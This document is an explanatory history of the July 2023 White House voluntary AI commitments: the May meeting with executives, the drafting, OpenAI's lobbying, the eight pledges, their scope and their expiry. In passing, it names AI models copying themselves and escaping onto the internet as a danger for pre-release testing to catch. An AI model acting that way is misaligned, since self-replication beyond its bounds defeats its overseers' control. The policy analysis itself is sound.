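# How OpenAI Came to Make the July 2023 White House AI Commitments

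## Why did the White House turn to the AI companies in spring 2023?

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House announced that seven American companies had made eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their artificial intelligence systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. The White House summarized the commitments in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and OpenAI published the full text the same day in a post, *Moving AI governance forward*.

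A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and no regulator enforces as such. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment, and perhaps a consumer-protection case if the promise misled its customers, but no agency can fine it simply for skipping a test it promised to run. A law binds companies whether they agree to it or not. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It reaches companies only where an existing statute lets an agency reach them, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, was subject to both limits. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial production, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023). President Donald Trump revoked the order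 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A month earlier, Shivaram (2024) had pointed out in *Biden's legacy on AI policy* that regulating AI companies would require Congress.

The White House offered the commitments as an interim step, not a replacement for rules. When it announced a second group of signatories that September, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

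Much of the text concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet released. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien called this explicit focus notable. They defined frontier models using a phrase from the commitments, "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That phrase comes from a sentence limiting the scope of the pledges that mention particular models, and it is narrower than the ordinary meaning. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in July 2023, was a frontier model in the ordinary sense, but it was also one of the sentence's examples of a model that future systems would have to surpass before those pledges applied.

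### What the government had to work with

At the start of 2023, the federal government had two recent documents on AI, and neither could make a company do anything. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science staff, had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) the previous October. The Blueprint sets out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and explanation, and leave people a human alternative. The Blueprint states on its disclaimer page that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023) noted that it contained no specific enforcement actions.

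The second document was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed NIST to write it, but NIST described it as guidance "for voluntary use" in a press release that Dark Reading reprinted as *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The framework divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how far to take them.

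The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), guessed that the White House had settled for a white paper in autumn 2022 because it foresaw trouble getting legislation through the next Congress. That was an outside lawyer's inference, but the fate of privacy legislation makes it believable. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited the personal data that companies may collect, cleared a House committee in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023. On 4 April, according to a White House transcript, Biden was still asking for a privacy law, with strict limits on data collection, a ban on advertising targeted at children, and a duty on companies to put health and safety first. Congress had failed to pass a bill that it had debated for years and that both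 parties had backed in committee, so it was unlikely to pass an AI statute within months.

The government did have some binding powers. In February Biden signed an executive order directing agencies to root out bias in the technology they used, including AI. In late April the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly declared that they would apply their existing authority to harms from AI. Lina Khan, the trade commission's chair, argued in a newspaper essay in early May that the government already had ample legal authority to regulate AI through its mandate over consumer protection and competition (Fung, *Biden administration unveils an AI plan ahead of meeting with tech CEOs*, CNN, 4 May).

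Khan had a point about fraud and unfair competition. But these powers mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and none of that spring's measures required developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or to tell the government the results.

### ChatGPT, social media and the wish for speed

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. CNN's Jeremy Diamond, who spoke to officials that June, gives the fullest account of what followed inside the White House in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. People who had advised the White House on AI told him they had worried, after the Blueprint, that the administration was paying too little attention to the subject. By spring, senior officials were meeting about it two or three times a week, and Biden's closest advisers regularly discussed it at their Saturday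 strategy sessions.

The chief of staff's office steered the work. Jeff Zients, who had become chief of staff in February, had long experience of the technology sector, and one senior official called him an "accelerator". Zients's deputy for policy, Bruce Reed, had been President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and later Vice President Biden's chief of staff, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, by Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that later hired him. Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the president's science adviser. Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) described her as one of the experts Biden turned to with questions about AI.

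All three were in the Oval Office when Biden watched a demonstration of ChatGPT, which Diamond dates to early April. An aide asked the chatbot to summarise *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and to turn the ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden had joked with Springsteen about the case when he gave him the National Medal of Arts a few weeks before. Prabhakar later told the story a little differently to Wired. As Quartz relayed it, she and Biden had ChatGPT explain the lawsuit to a first grader and then write a legal brief, and the president also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog Commander behind the Oval Office desk. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024), the Wired profile, puts the scene in March. The medal ceremony was on 21 March, so the accounts are at most a couple of weeks apart, and they agree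 on the lawsuit.

It is tempting to make this demonstration the turning point, and Levy's profile comes close to doing so. Diamond's report counts against that. Biden ended the meeting by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, but by then, Diamond wrote, this had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. The demonstration seems to have added the president's personal interest to an effort already under way. (Reed told the Associated Press another popular story, about Biden watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI as its villain. The film reached cinemas in July 2023, so it can have had no part in the decisions of the spring.)

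Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint and had since left the White House, gave Diamond a more political explanation. He said ChatGPT had served "to democratize the fear". Specialists had known of the problems for years, but now voters could try the technology for themselves, and Congress and the White House both sped up their work on it. His account suggests that public attention mattered at least as much as any new technical finding, though it does not contradict what the officials said about their own alarm.

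Officials repeatedly compared AI to social media. The Associated Press, in the story that Fortune carried, reported Biden's view that the government had been late to address social media's risks and that young Americans were now living with the effects on their mental health. That story appeared on the day Biden signed his executive order, when his staff had good reason to present him as far-sighted. But Biden had already voiced this concern on 4 April, while opening a meeting of his council of science advisers. He said that social media had "already shown us the harm that powerful technologies can do without the right safeguards", and that tech companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before making them public. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said that it "remains to be seen" and that it "could be".

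White House officials were preoccupied with speed because they believed Washington had moved too late last time. Zients told Diamond that on AI "you've got to measure time in weeks", because the technology would overtake any slower response. He recalled Biden telling him that they could not move at a normal government pace.

Speed is a large part of why the White House asked for promises. Congress could not pass a law in weeks. An executive order was quicker, but the one on AI took until the end of October. A handful of companies could bind themselves, if only loosely, as soon as they agreed on a text, and the Associated Press observed that the White House had taken advantage of the fact that many of the leading developers were American. But none of the officials whom Diamond or the Associated Press quoted described the White House choosing promises over rules; they described pursuing everything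 at once. In June officials acknowledged to Diamond that some aspects of AI would require legislation. On the day of the announcement, Zients said the government should be "pulling every lever" in an Axios interview, *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023).

### The meeting of 4 May

The administration raised its concerns with the companies at a meeting on 4 May 2023. The evening before, a senior official briefed reporters in a telephone call, transcribed in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). When one reporter asked whether the meeting was a prelude to a push for legislation, the official replied that the president had been clear about the need for Congress to act, then turned to the companies' own responsibility for their systems. Another reporter asked whether the administration trusted these companies to check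 their products, given Silicon Valley's history with social media. The official did not answer yes or no, but said that many of the companies had already spoken about their responsibilities and that the White House wanted a conversation about "how they're going to fulfill those pledges".

So the administration went into the meeting intending to hold the companies to what they had already said in public. That morning, the White House announced a small example of this approach. It said Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had committed to open their models to public testing that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, though no law required them to. The same announcement included $140 million for seven new AI research institutes and a plan for draft rules on the government's own use of AI.

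Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting, which was closed to the press. The official readout from the White House names four guests: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet. Facing them, besides Harris, were nine officials:

- Gina Raimondo, secretary of commerce
- Arati Prabhakar, science adviser
- Jeff Zients, chief of staff
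- Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff
- Mike Donilon, senior adviser to the president
- Jake Sullivan, national security adviser
- Susan Rice, domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council
- Stuart Delery, White House counsel

Biden dropped in and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," according to the Associated Press report that SecurityWeek ran as *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks*. He said he hoped they could "educate us" about what society most needed.

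Meta was not at the meeting, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called AI the company's largest single investment. An administration official told Fung that the White House had not invited Meta because the meeting "was focused on companies currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. Meta, which declined to comment, had no chatbot like ChatGPT on the market at the time. The official's explanation fits Anthropic less well, since most people who used its model Claude in May 2023 did so through other companies' products. Meta, Amazon and Inflection all joined in the July commitments.

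According to the readout, the officials made broad requests. They called on the executives to model responsible behaviour, put appropriate safeguards in place and protect people's rights and safety, and they named the Blueprint and the NIST framework, neither of which was binding, as the standards to follow. Harris was firmer after the meeting. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that she had told the executives of their "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and she raised the possibility of new regulations and legislation.

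According to the readout, the discussion centred on three needs: for companies to be more transparent with policymakers and the public about their AI systems; for ways to evaluate and verify that the systems were safe, secure and effective; and for the systems to be secure against malicious actors and attacks.

These areas look much like the headings of the July commitments, which are safety, security and trust. Evaluation corresponds to safety, where the companies promised red-teaming, or testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Protection from attack corresponds to security, where they promised to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Transparency corresponds to trust, which includes public reports on what a model can and cannot do. The match is loose in places. For example, the July text lists a promise to share information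 with governments under safety, though it is surely a matter of transparency.

The resemblance supports the claim that the officials' concerns of early May were still recognisable eleven weeks later. It does not prove that the July text descended from the May conversation, because the categories were older than both. On the call the evening before that conversation, the official had asked for systems that were "trustworthy and safe and secure" before release. NIST's January framework lists safety, security and transparency among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The fact sheet's first heading, about ensuring that products are safe before introducing them to the public, closely matches Biden's sentence of 4 April. Anyone drafting such a text that summer, in the government or at a company, could have drawn on these earlier words.

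The executives conceded little that day. They agreed with the officials that safeguards needed more work and committed to keep talking to the administration. Harris wrote that she looked forward to "follow through and follow up in the weeks to come".

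## How were the commitments worked out between May and July?

The follow-up took eleven weeks and happened mostly in private. The fullest account of how it began is Politico's profile of Bruce Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, published the week of the October executive order. According to the profile, the White House told the four companies in May to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with them to draft a document setting out what they might agree to.

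The profile does not name the source of the one-month message. Reed seldom talks to the press but gave Politico two interviews, so the most likely source is Reed or someone close to him.

Reed had done similar work in 2018, when he helped broker California's privacy law as an adviser to Common Sense Media. The bill had to satisfy a property developer who had put millions into a ballot initiative, but it also had to avoid provoking Silicon Valley into killing it. The developer credited Reed with working out that Apple might negotiate. A state senator remembered finding him still going over the wording at three or four in the morning. The bill passed, although privacy advocates thought it too weak and the industry thought it too broad. This history makes it easy to believe that Reed's office drafted the commitments in 2023.

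### From four companies to seven

The earliest dated evidence of the talks is OpenAI's written testimony for a Senate hearing on 16 May, twelve days after the White House meeting. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) mentioned the meeting and said OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps" against the risks, so OpenAI was already expecting some kind of joint announcement. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that the industry did not have to wait for Congress and that he hoped for voluntary action.

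A second document, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dates from 12 June, shortly after the companies' month was up. It answered a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, for public comment on how to hold AI developers accountable. In it, OpenAI saw a role for itself and others in making "voluntary commitments" on testing before release, content provenance (ways of showing where text or an image came from), and trust and safety. Testing and provenance both became pledges in July. The filing does not mention the White House talks, but it shows that OpenAI was already thinking about voluntary commitments on some of the same subjects nearly six weeks before the announcement.

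The fact sheet is the main source for the other meetings. After the May meeting, the White House hosted another at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. The fact sheet doesn't include a date or guest list. The companies had their own reasons to discuss security, since their model weights were their most valuable property and could be stolen by copying. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI let only Microsoft hold the weights of its most powerful models, partly to protect its intellectual property, so the pledge to guard unreleased weights was probably one of the easier ones to agree on.

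In June Biden met experts and researchers in San Francisco, and early in July Harris met leaders of consumer protection, labour and civil rights groups. The White House listed both meetings as part of its wider work on AI but did not connect either to the text of the commitments. The leaders Harris met had little time left to change it. Reed had heard from critics of the industry earlier that spring, when he met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped to set up. An anonymous participant told Politico that Tristan Harris had said society had lost its "first battle with AI", over social media.

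The administration also consulted twenty foreign governments on the commitments before announcing them. The fact sheet lists close allies such as Britain, Japan and Australia, as well as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. It also lists France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but not the European Union itself, which was then writing its own AI law. Officials presumably had at least an outline of the commitments to discuss some time before 21 July. It is unknown whether any of the governments asked for changes or got them.

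Barack Obama's part is harder to judge. In NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*, aides to both men said that Biden asked Obama to advise his staff after the two spoke by phone in June. They said Obama had been particularly helpful in laying the groundwork for companies to accept testing of their models before release. An Obama aide told ABC News much the same. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that Obama had met industry leaders and pressed them on bias and discrimination as well as national security. Zients praised Obama on the record, but only in general terms. The specific claim about testing came from unnamed aides in the week of the executive order, when both camps could share credit for a success. The aides gave no dates for Obama's conversations with the companies.

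The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI and the White House were both pursuing testing before the June call. OpenAI had brought in outside testers for GPT-4 before releasing it in March, the White House had announced the public test at DEF CON on 4 May, and Altman had asked the Senate for mandatory testing on 16 May. Obama may still have persuaded less willing companies to agree, or widened what the companies agreed to test for. The testing pledge does cover effects on society as well as biological and cyber risks, though the administration had made discrimination a concern in its Blueprint long before.

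The growth of the group is the least documented step. The fact sheet does not explain when or why Amazon, Inflection and Meta joined the four companies from the May meeting. The date matters because a company that joined in May could have helped shape the text, while one that joined in mid-July could do little more than sign or decline. The commitment on model weights is one faint clue about Meta. According to the fact sheet, the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". That wording suited Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the fact sheet came out. Meta may have bargained for it, or the drafters may never have meant to stop companies from deliberately publishing weights.

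### Who wrote the text?

According to Politico, the White House asked for ideas and Reed's office compiled a document with the companies. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, described the process in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He said Biden and Harris brought the chief executives in "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments", officials "then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies came back with the result in July. In the fact sheet, the White House said that the administration had "secured" the commitments, but also that the companies had "chosen to undertake" them immediately.

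These accounts largely agree. In all of them the White House took the initiative and the companies agreed to the outcome, and both Politico and Buchanan described the work in between as joint. They differ on what the White House asked for in May. If it asked for ideas about rules, as Politico reported, then it turned to voluntary pledges once it was clear how little could be done quickly. If Buchanan is right, pledges were the aim from the start. Evidence from the time slightly favours Buchanan's account, because the official who briefed reporters on the eve of the meeting was already talking about how the companies would fulfil their pledges. But Buchanan was looking back from 2024, when he knew what the talks had produced, and the two requests may have sounded much alike at the meeting.

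The word "secured" in the three accounts could describe either a hard negotiation or seven companies writing down what they already did. The accounts don't establish which, because they don't show what the White House asked for and failed to get, or which clauses came from which side. Buchanan did say that the public reports on new models had been a big request from civil society. According to Politico, officials answered critics who called the pledges toothless by saying that this was what was possible in a month. The announcement took much longer than that, so either the talks overran or the month covered only the companies' first ideas.

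Buchanan's position has since drawn criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how he came to the White House. He was on loan from a Georgetown University research centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The records concern his hiring and do not show that Anthropic or anyone else dictated any part of the commitments.

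### What OpenAI was asking for

While these talks went on, OpenAI was publicly asking for much stronger measures. At the 16 May hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms. Altman proposed three, according to the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the stated thresholds.

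When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed Altman, he said the licensing scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and "not for what these models are capable of today". Six days later, he and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the same distinction in a post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They said companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" should be free of licences and audits.

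According to the post, companies could first agree voluntarily to adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put the requirements into effect. The July commitments closely matched that first step. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July with OpenAI staff among its co-authors, called industry self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to help set standards and make companies comply.

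The commitments included very little of the stronger programme. They contain no licensing requirement, no register of large training runs and no international inspectorate. Their absence is weak evidence that the White House rejected those ideas, since companies cannot create a licensing agency themselves. Audits are a better test, because the companies could have promised those. Under the fact sheet, independent experts carry out part of the testing before release, but there is no mention of a pass mark, and nobody outside the company can stop a release.

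OpenAI's position on audits grew more cautious between May and June. In May, Altman told Kennedy that he would require them. In its June filing, OpenAI said only that outside assessments "may be increasingly valuable", and it left open who should conduct them and what standards they should apply. The July pledge is closer to the June filing than to Altman's answer in May.

The commitments also resemble OpenAI's proposals in being more lenient towards existing models. OpenAI wanted to require licences only for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe, and the scope sentence in the July text exempts existing models from several pledges. OpenAI may have suggested the exemption, but every company with a product on the market had the same reason to want it.

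### Anna Makanju and the charge of regulatory capture

Anna Makanju ran OpenAI's dealings with governments. She joined the company in September 2021 after working on technology regulation at Facebook, according to BusinessDay. Before that, she spent eight years in the Obama administration, including as special policy adviser for Europe and Eurasia to Vice President Biden, according to PD Soros' *About Anna Makanju*. Reed also worked for Biden in those years. The connection probably helped OpenAI get a hearing, but her work for Biden was in foreign policy and isn't evidence of a private channel on AI.

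By June 2023 she led a team of five policy experts, and Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was part of the effort. Its president, Brad Smith, told the newspaper that he and Altman commented on each other's draft memos and blog posts, and that the two companies had coordinated their messages before the White House meeting, which two other companies also attended.

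Critics feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said of Altman, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." She argued that his proposals on licensing and testing could favour established companies like his. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in May, told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us".

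Schaake's objection is strongest against licences, which an established company can afford more easily than a newcomer, but the commitments didn't include any. Marcus's objection fits the commitments better. Altman testified in May that outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release, and that OpenAI had controls against insider threats, paid people who reported security flaws, and had published findings about GPT-4's risks. All four practices have counterparts among the eight pledges, so OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, though the White House may have been trying to bring the other companies up to the same level.

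Makanju argued that companies should go to governments early. She told The New York Times that Altman had long held this view, and that OpenAI did not want AI "to be like previous technological revolutions". A Washington Post profile of her, as summarised by Best of AI, contrasted her approach with the technology industry's habit of engaging with regulators only after a crisis. Her argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI should have stayed away from Washington, but it does not address Schaake's point, because a company that arrives early has more chance to steer the rules, whatever its motives.

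## What did the seven companies agree to on 21 July 2023?

Biden announced the commitments in a speech of about six minutes in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, represented the company instead of Altman. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* lists the other guests as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta, Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud business and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection. Amodei was the only one to return of the four chief executives who had come in May.

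Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to the White House transcript, but said that managing AI's risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised to work with both parties on legislation and to take executive action "in the weeks ahead", and the executive order followed fourteen weeks later.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the commitments, with two under safety, two under security and four under trust.

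**Safety.** The companies committed to red-teaming, in which their own staff and independent experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They would pay "significant attention" to five subjects:

- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop
- whether it can find or exploit flaws in software
- what it can do when connected to tools and other systems, including physical ones
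- whether it can copy itself
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society

The list is fairly specific, and it includes self-copying, the example Altman had given the Senate in May. But each company designs its own tests and decides which releases are "major". Ee and O'Brien pointed out that outside experts might see only an early version of a model, which the company could keep changing before release. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023) noted that companies had to report risks such as bias or misuse but not eliminate them.

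The companies also agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. On this point, they firmly committed only to setting up or joining a forum for common standards. Such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information, but a company could join and share very little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later. Suleyman told the Associated Press (2023) of a stronger arrangement, in which testers would try to break each company's models "and then share those methods with the other large language model developers".

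**Security.** The companies committed to give access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The standard is the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so it is lower for a company that protects those poorly. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the companies already had a financial reason to guard the weights, because training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars.

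The other security commitment is to use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. A company could also meet it by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

**Trust.** The companies committed to develop watermarks, provenance records or both for audio and visual content, along with tools for checking whether an item came from their systems. A watermark is a signal placed in generated content so that software can later recognise it. This commitment has more exceptions than any of the others. It leaves out text, an omission that Caleb Withers of CNAS called a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems at the time mainly produced text. It also leaves out the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily tell from reality. It covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets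 no deadline for developing one.

The companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but the company decides when to use it. The commitments include no deadline for publishing a report after a release.

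In the last two commitments, the companies promised to "prioritize" research on societal risks, including bias and privacy, and to support the use of frontier systems against problems such as climate change and cancer. They named no sums, projects or dates, and almost any research programme would satisfy these commitments.

### Which models did the commitments cover?

Five of the eight commitments apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". These five cover red-teaming, protection of model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports, and they impose the most definite duties. The text names five released models that a new one would have to surpass: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The five commitments therefore covered no model that the public could use on the day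 of the announcement, and OpenAI owed no new test or report on GPT-4.

Whether the commitments covered OpenAI's later models depends on what the "current" frontier means. If it means the frontier in July 2023, they cover any later model that surpasses GPT-4 and its contemporaries. If it means the frontier when a new model is released, they cover that model only if it surpasses everything already on the market.

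GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to software developers on 14 April 2025, shows why it matters whether the bar was fixed in July 2023 or moves with the frontier. Willison (2025) reported that it scored higher on coding tests than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two of GPT-4's own successors. If the bar was fixed, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly in scope, and OpenAI should have published a report on it, unless a model offered only to developers was not a "significant" public release. If the bar moves, OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was out of scope because stronger models, including some of its own, were already on sale. The company published no safety report at launch, and its spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a summary by AllSides (2025). That remark was not a formal interpretation of the July text, but it makes sense only if the frontier moves. Two days after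 the launch, OpenAI (2025) did publish a safety report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

The wording of the clause fits a fixed bar somewhat better. If the bar moved, a list of named models would have been out of date within months, and Fist, writing three days after the announcement, treated GPT-4 as the level a model had to exceed. However, people normally use "frontier" for something that advances, and a fixed bar would eventually cover small, cheap models that nobody thinks dangerous. But under a moving bar, OpenAI's most powerful model yet would be exempt if a rival had released a slightly stronger one a week earlier.

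The text specifies neither a test for "overall more powerful" nor a judge. Models also cannot be ranked in a single order. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 at coding, for example, but that does not make it more powerful overall. In practice, each company decides whether its own model is in scope.

The White House added eight more signatories on 12 September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability), and Apple joined in July 2024, according to a later White House statement. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) has a different scope clause, which compares a new model with the most advanced one from the same company. This change was probably necessary, since most of the newcomers had no general-purpose model near the frontier and the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. *Voluntary AI Commitments* also adds qualifications,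 such as requiring testers to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". OpenAI's post still has the July wording.

### When would the commitments end?

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They did not specify in that clause whose regulations count, or how many of the eight subjects those regulations must cover.

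The expiry condition is more workable if regulations need to match only the core duties of testing, security and disclosure. If they had to match all eight commitments, the commitments would probably never expire, because no legislature is likely to order AI companies to work on early cancer detection. The European Union's AI Act could plausibly meet the narrower condition. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. But much of the documentation goes to regulators, whereas the companies promised to report to the public.

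California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, is stronger on that point. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and a report with each new frontier model. However, it concentrates on catastrophic risks and does not cover bias or watermarking. The two laws together cover most of the core, but the clause does not specify whether a combination of partial laws would be enough.

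One could also argue that only American federal rules should count, because the preamble to the July text calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and refers to bipartisan legislation, which suggests Congress. But the drafters knew about the European law and could have written "federal legislation", which they did not. Bloomberg Government reported that a White House official estimated that week that the European law would take at least two years to affect AI companies.

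The behaviour of the signatories and the White House gives some evidence of when the commitments end. Biden's October 2023 order overlapped with them on safety testing, but the White House evidently did not think the order had ended them, since it signed up Apple nine months later. Anthropic did not treat the change of president as ending them either. It removed the commitments from its website in March 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The clause on how long the commitments last also uses the verb "intend", and a company can change its intentions before any regulation takes effect.

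### The draft, the final text and the fact sheet

Bloomberg obtained a draft the day before the announcement, and Gulf News (2023) carried its story. The eight items listed in the story closely match the final ones, including the limit to audio and visual content. Bloomberg described the draft as focused on generative AI, "the most powerful existing AI models and even more capable future models", but the final text exempts existing models from the five most definite commitments. Bloomberg also wrote that the draft commitments would expire when Congress passed legislation on the issues. The final text instead refers to regulations coming into force, which an agency, a state or a foreign government might issue.

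If Bloomberg described the draft accurately, the companies may have won an exemption for their existing products very late in the talks. This would have spared them new tests and reports on everything they were selling. The change to the expiry clause less clearly favored either side. It widened the range of rules that could end the commitments, but it also kept them in force after a law had passed, until the law took effect.

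However, Bloomberg's wording may have been loose. The final scope clause names GPT-4 and four other existing models as the level that covered models must exceed, and a reporter summarising it in a hurry could easily mistake them for the models covered. The reporter could also have paraphrased "regulations" as "legislation", since the story was largely about Congress. Without the draft, the differences are only a reason to suspect late bargaining.

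The fact sheet survives in full and is broader than the text it summarises. It commits the companies to testing "their AI systems before their release", with no scope limit. It refers to labelling AI-generated "content", with no exception for text, and Axios reported that the pledge covered text. It does not mention expiry. It also sets a condition that companies release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". The full text lacks even that condition, because it deals only with unreleased weights. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the condition "a gaping hole", because other people can strip the safeguards from published weights. An uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models had appeared online within a day of release.

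All of these omissions from the fact sheet made the commitments sound stronger, which suited the White House because it wanted to show that it had secured something substantial. Someone who read only the fact sheet would have expected OpenAI to test every new system before release, which was considerably more than the company had agreed to.

### First reactions

Axios reported that the eight commitments seemed to contain no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept them, and that the White House could not give a timetable for companies to report their progress or for outsiders to check it. Fist welcomed the pledges but wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them. Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, told Axios that there would be "waves of action", but this did not address the complaint about the existing commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary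 Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that there was still no mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

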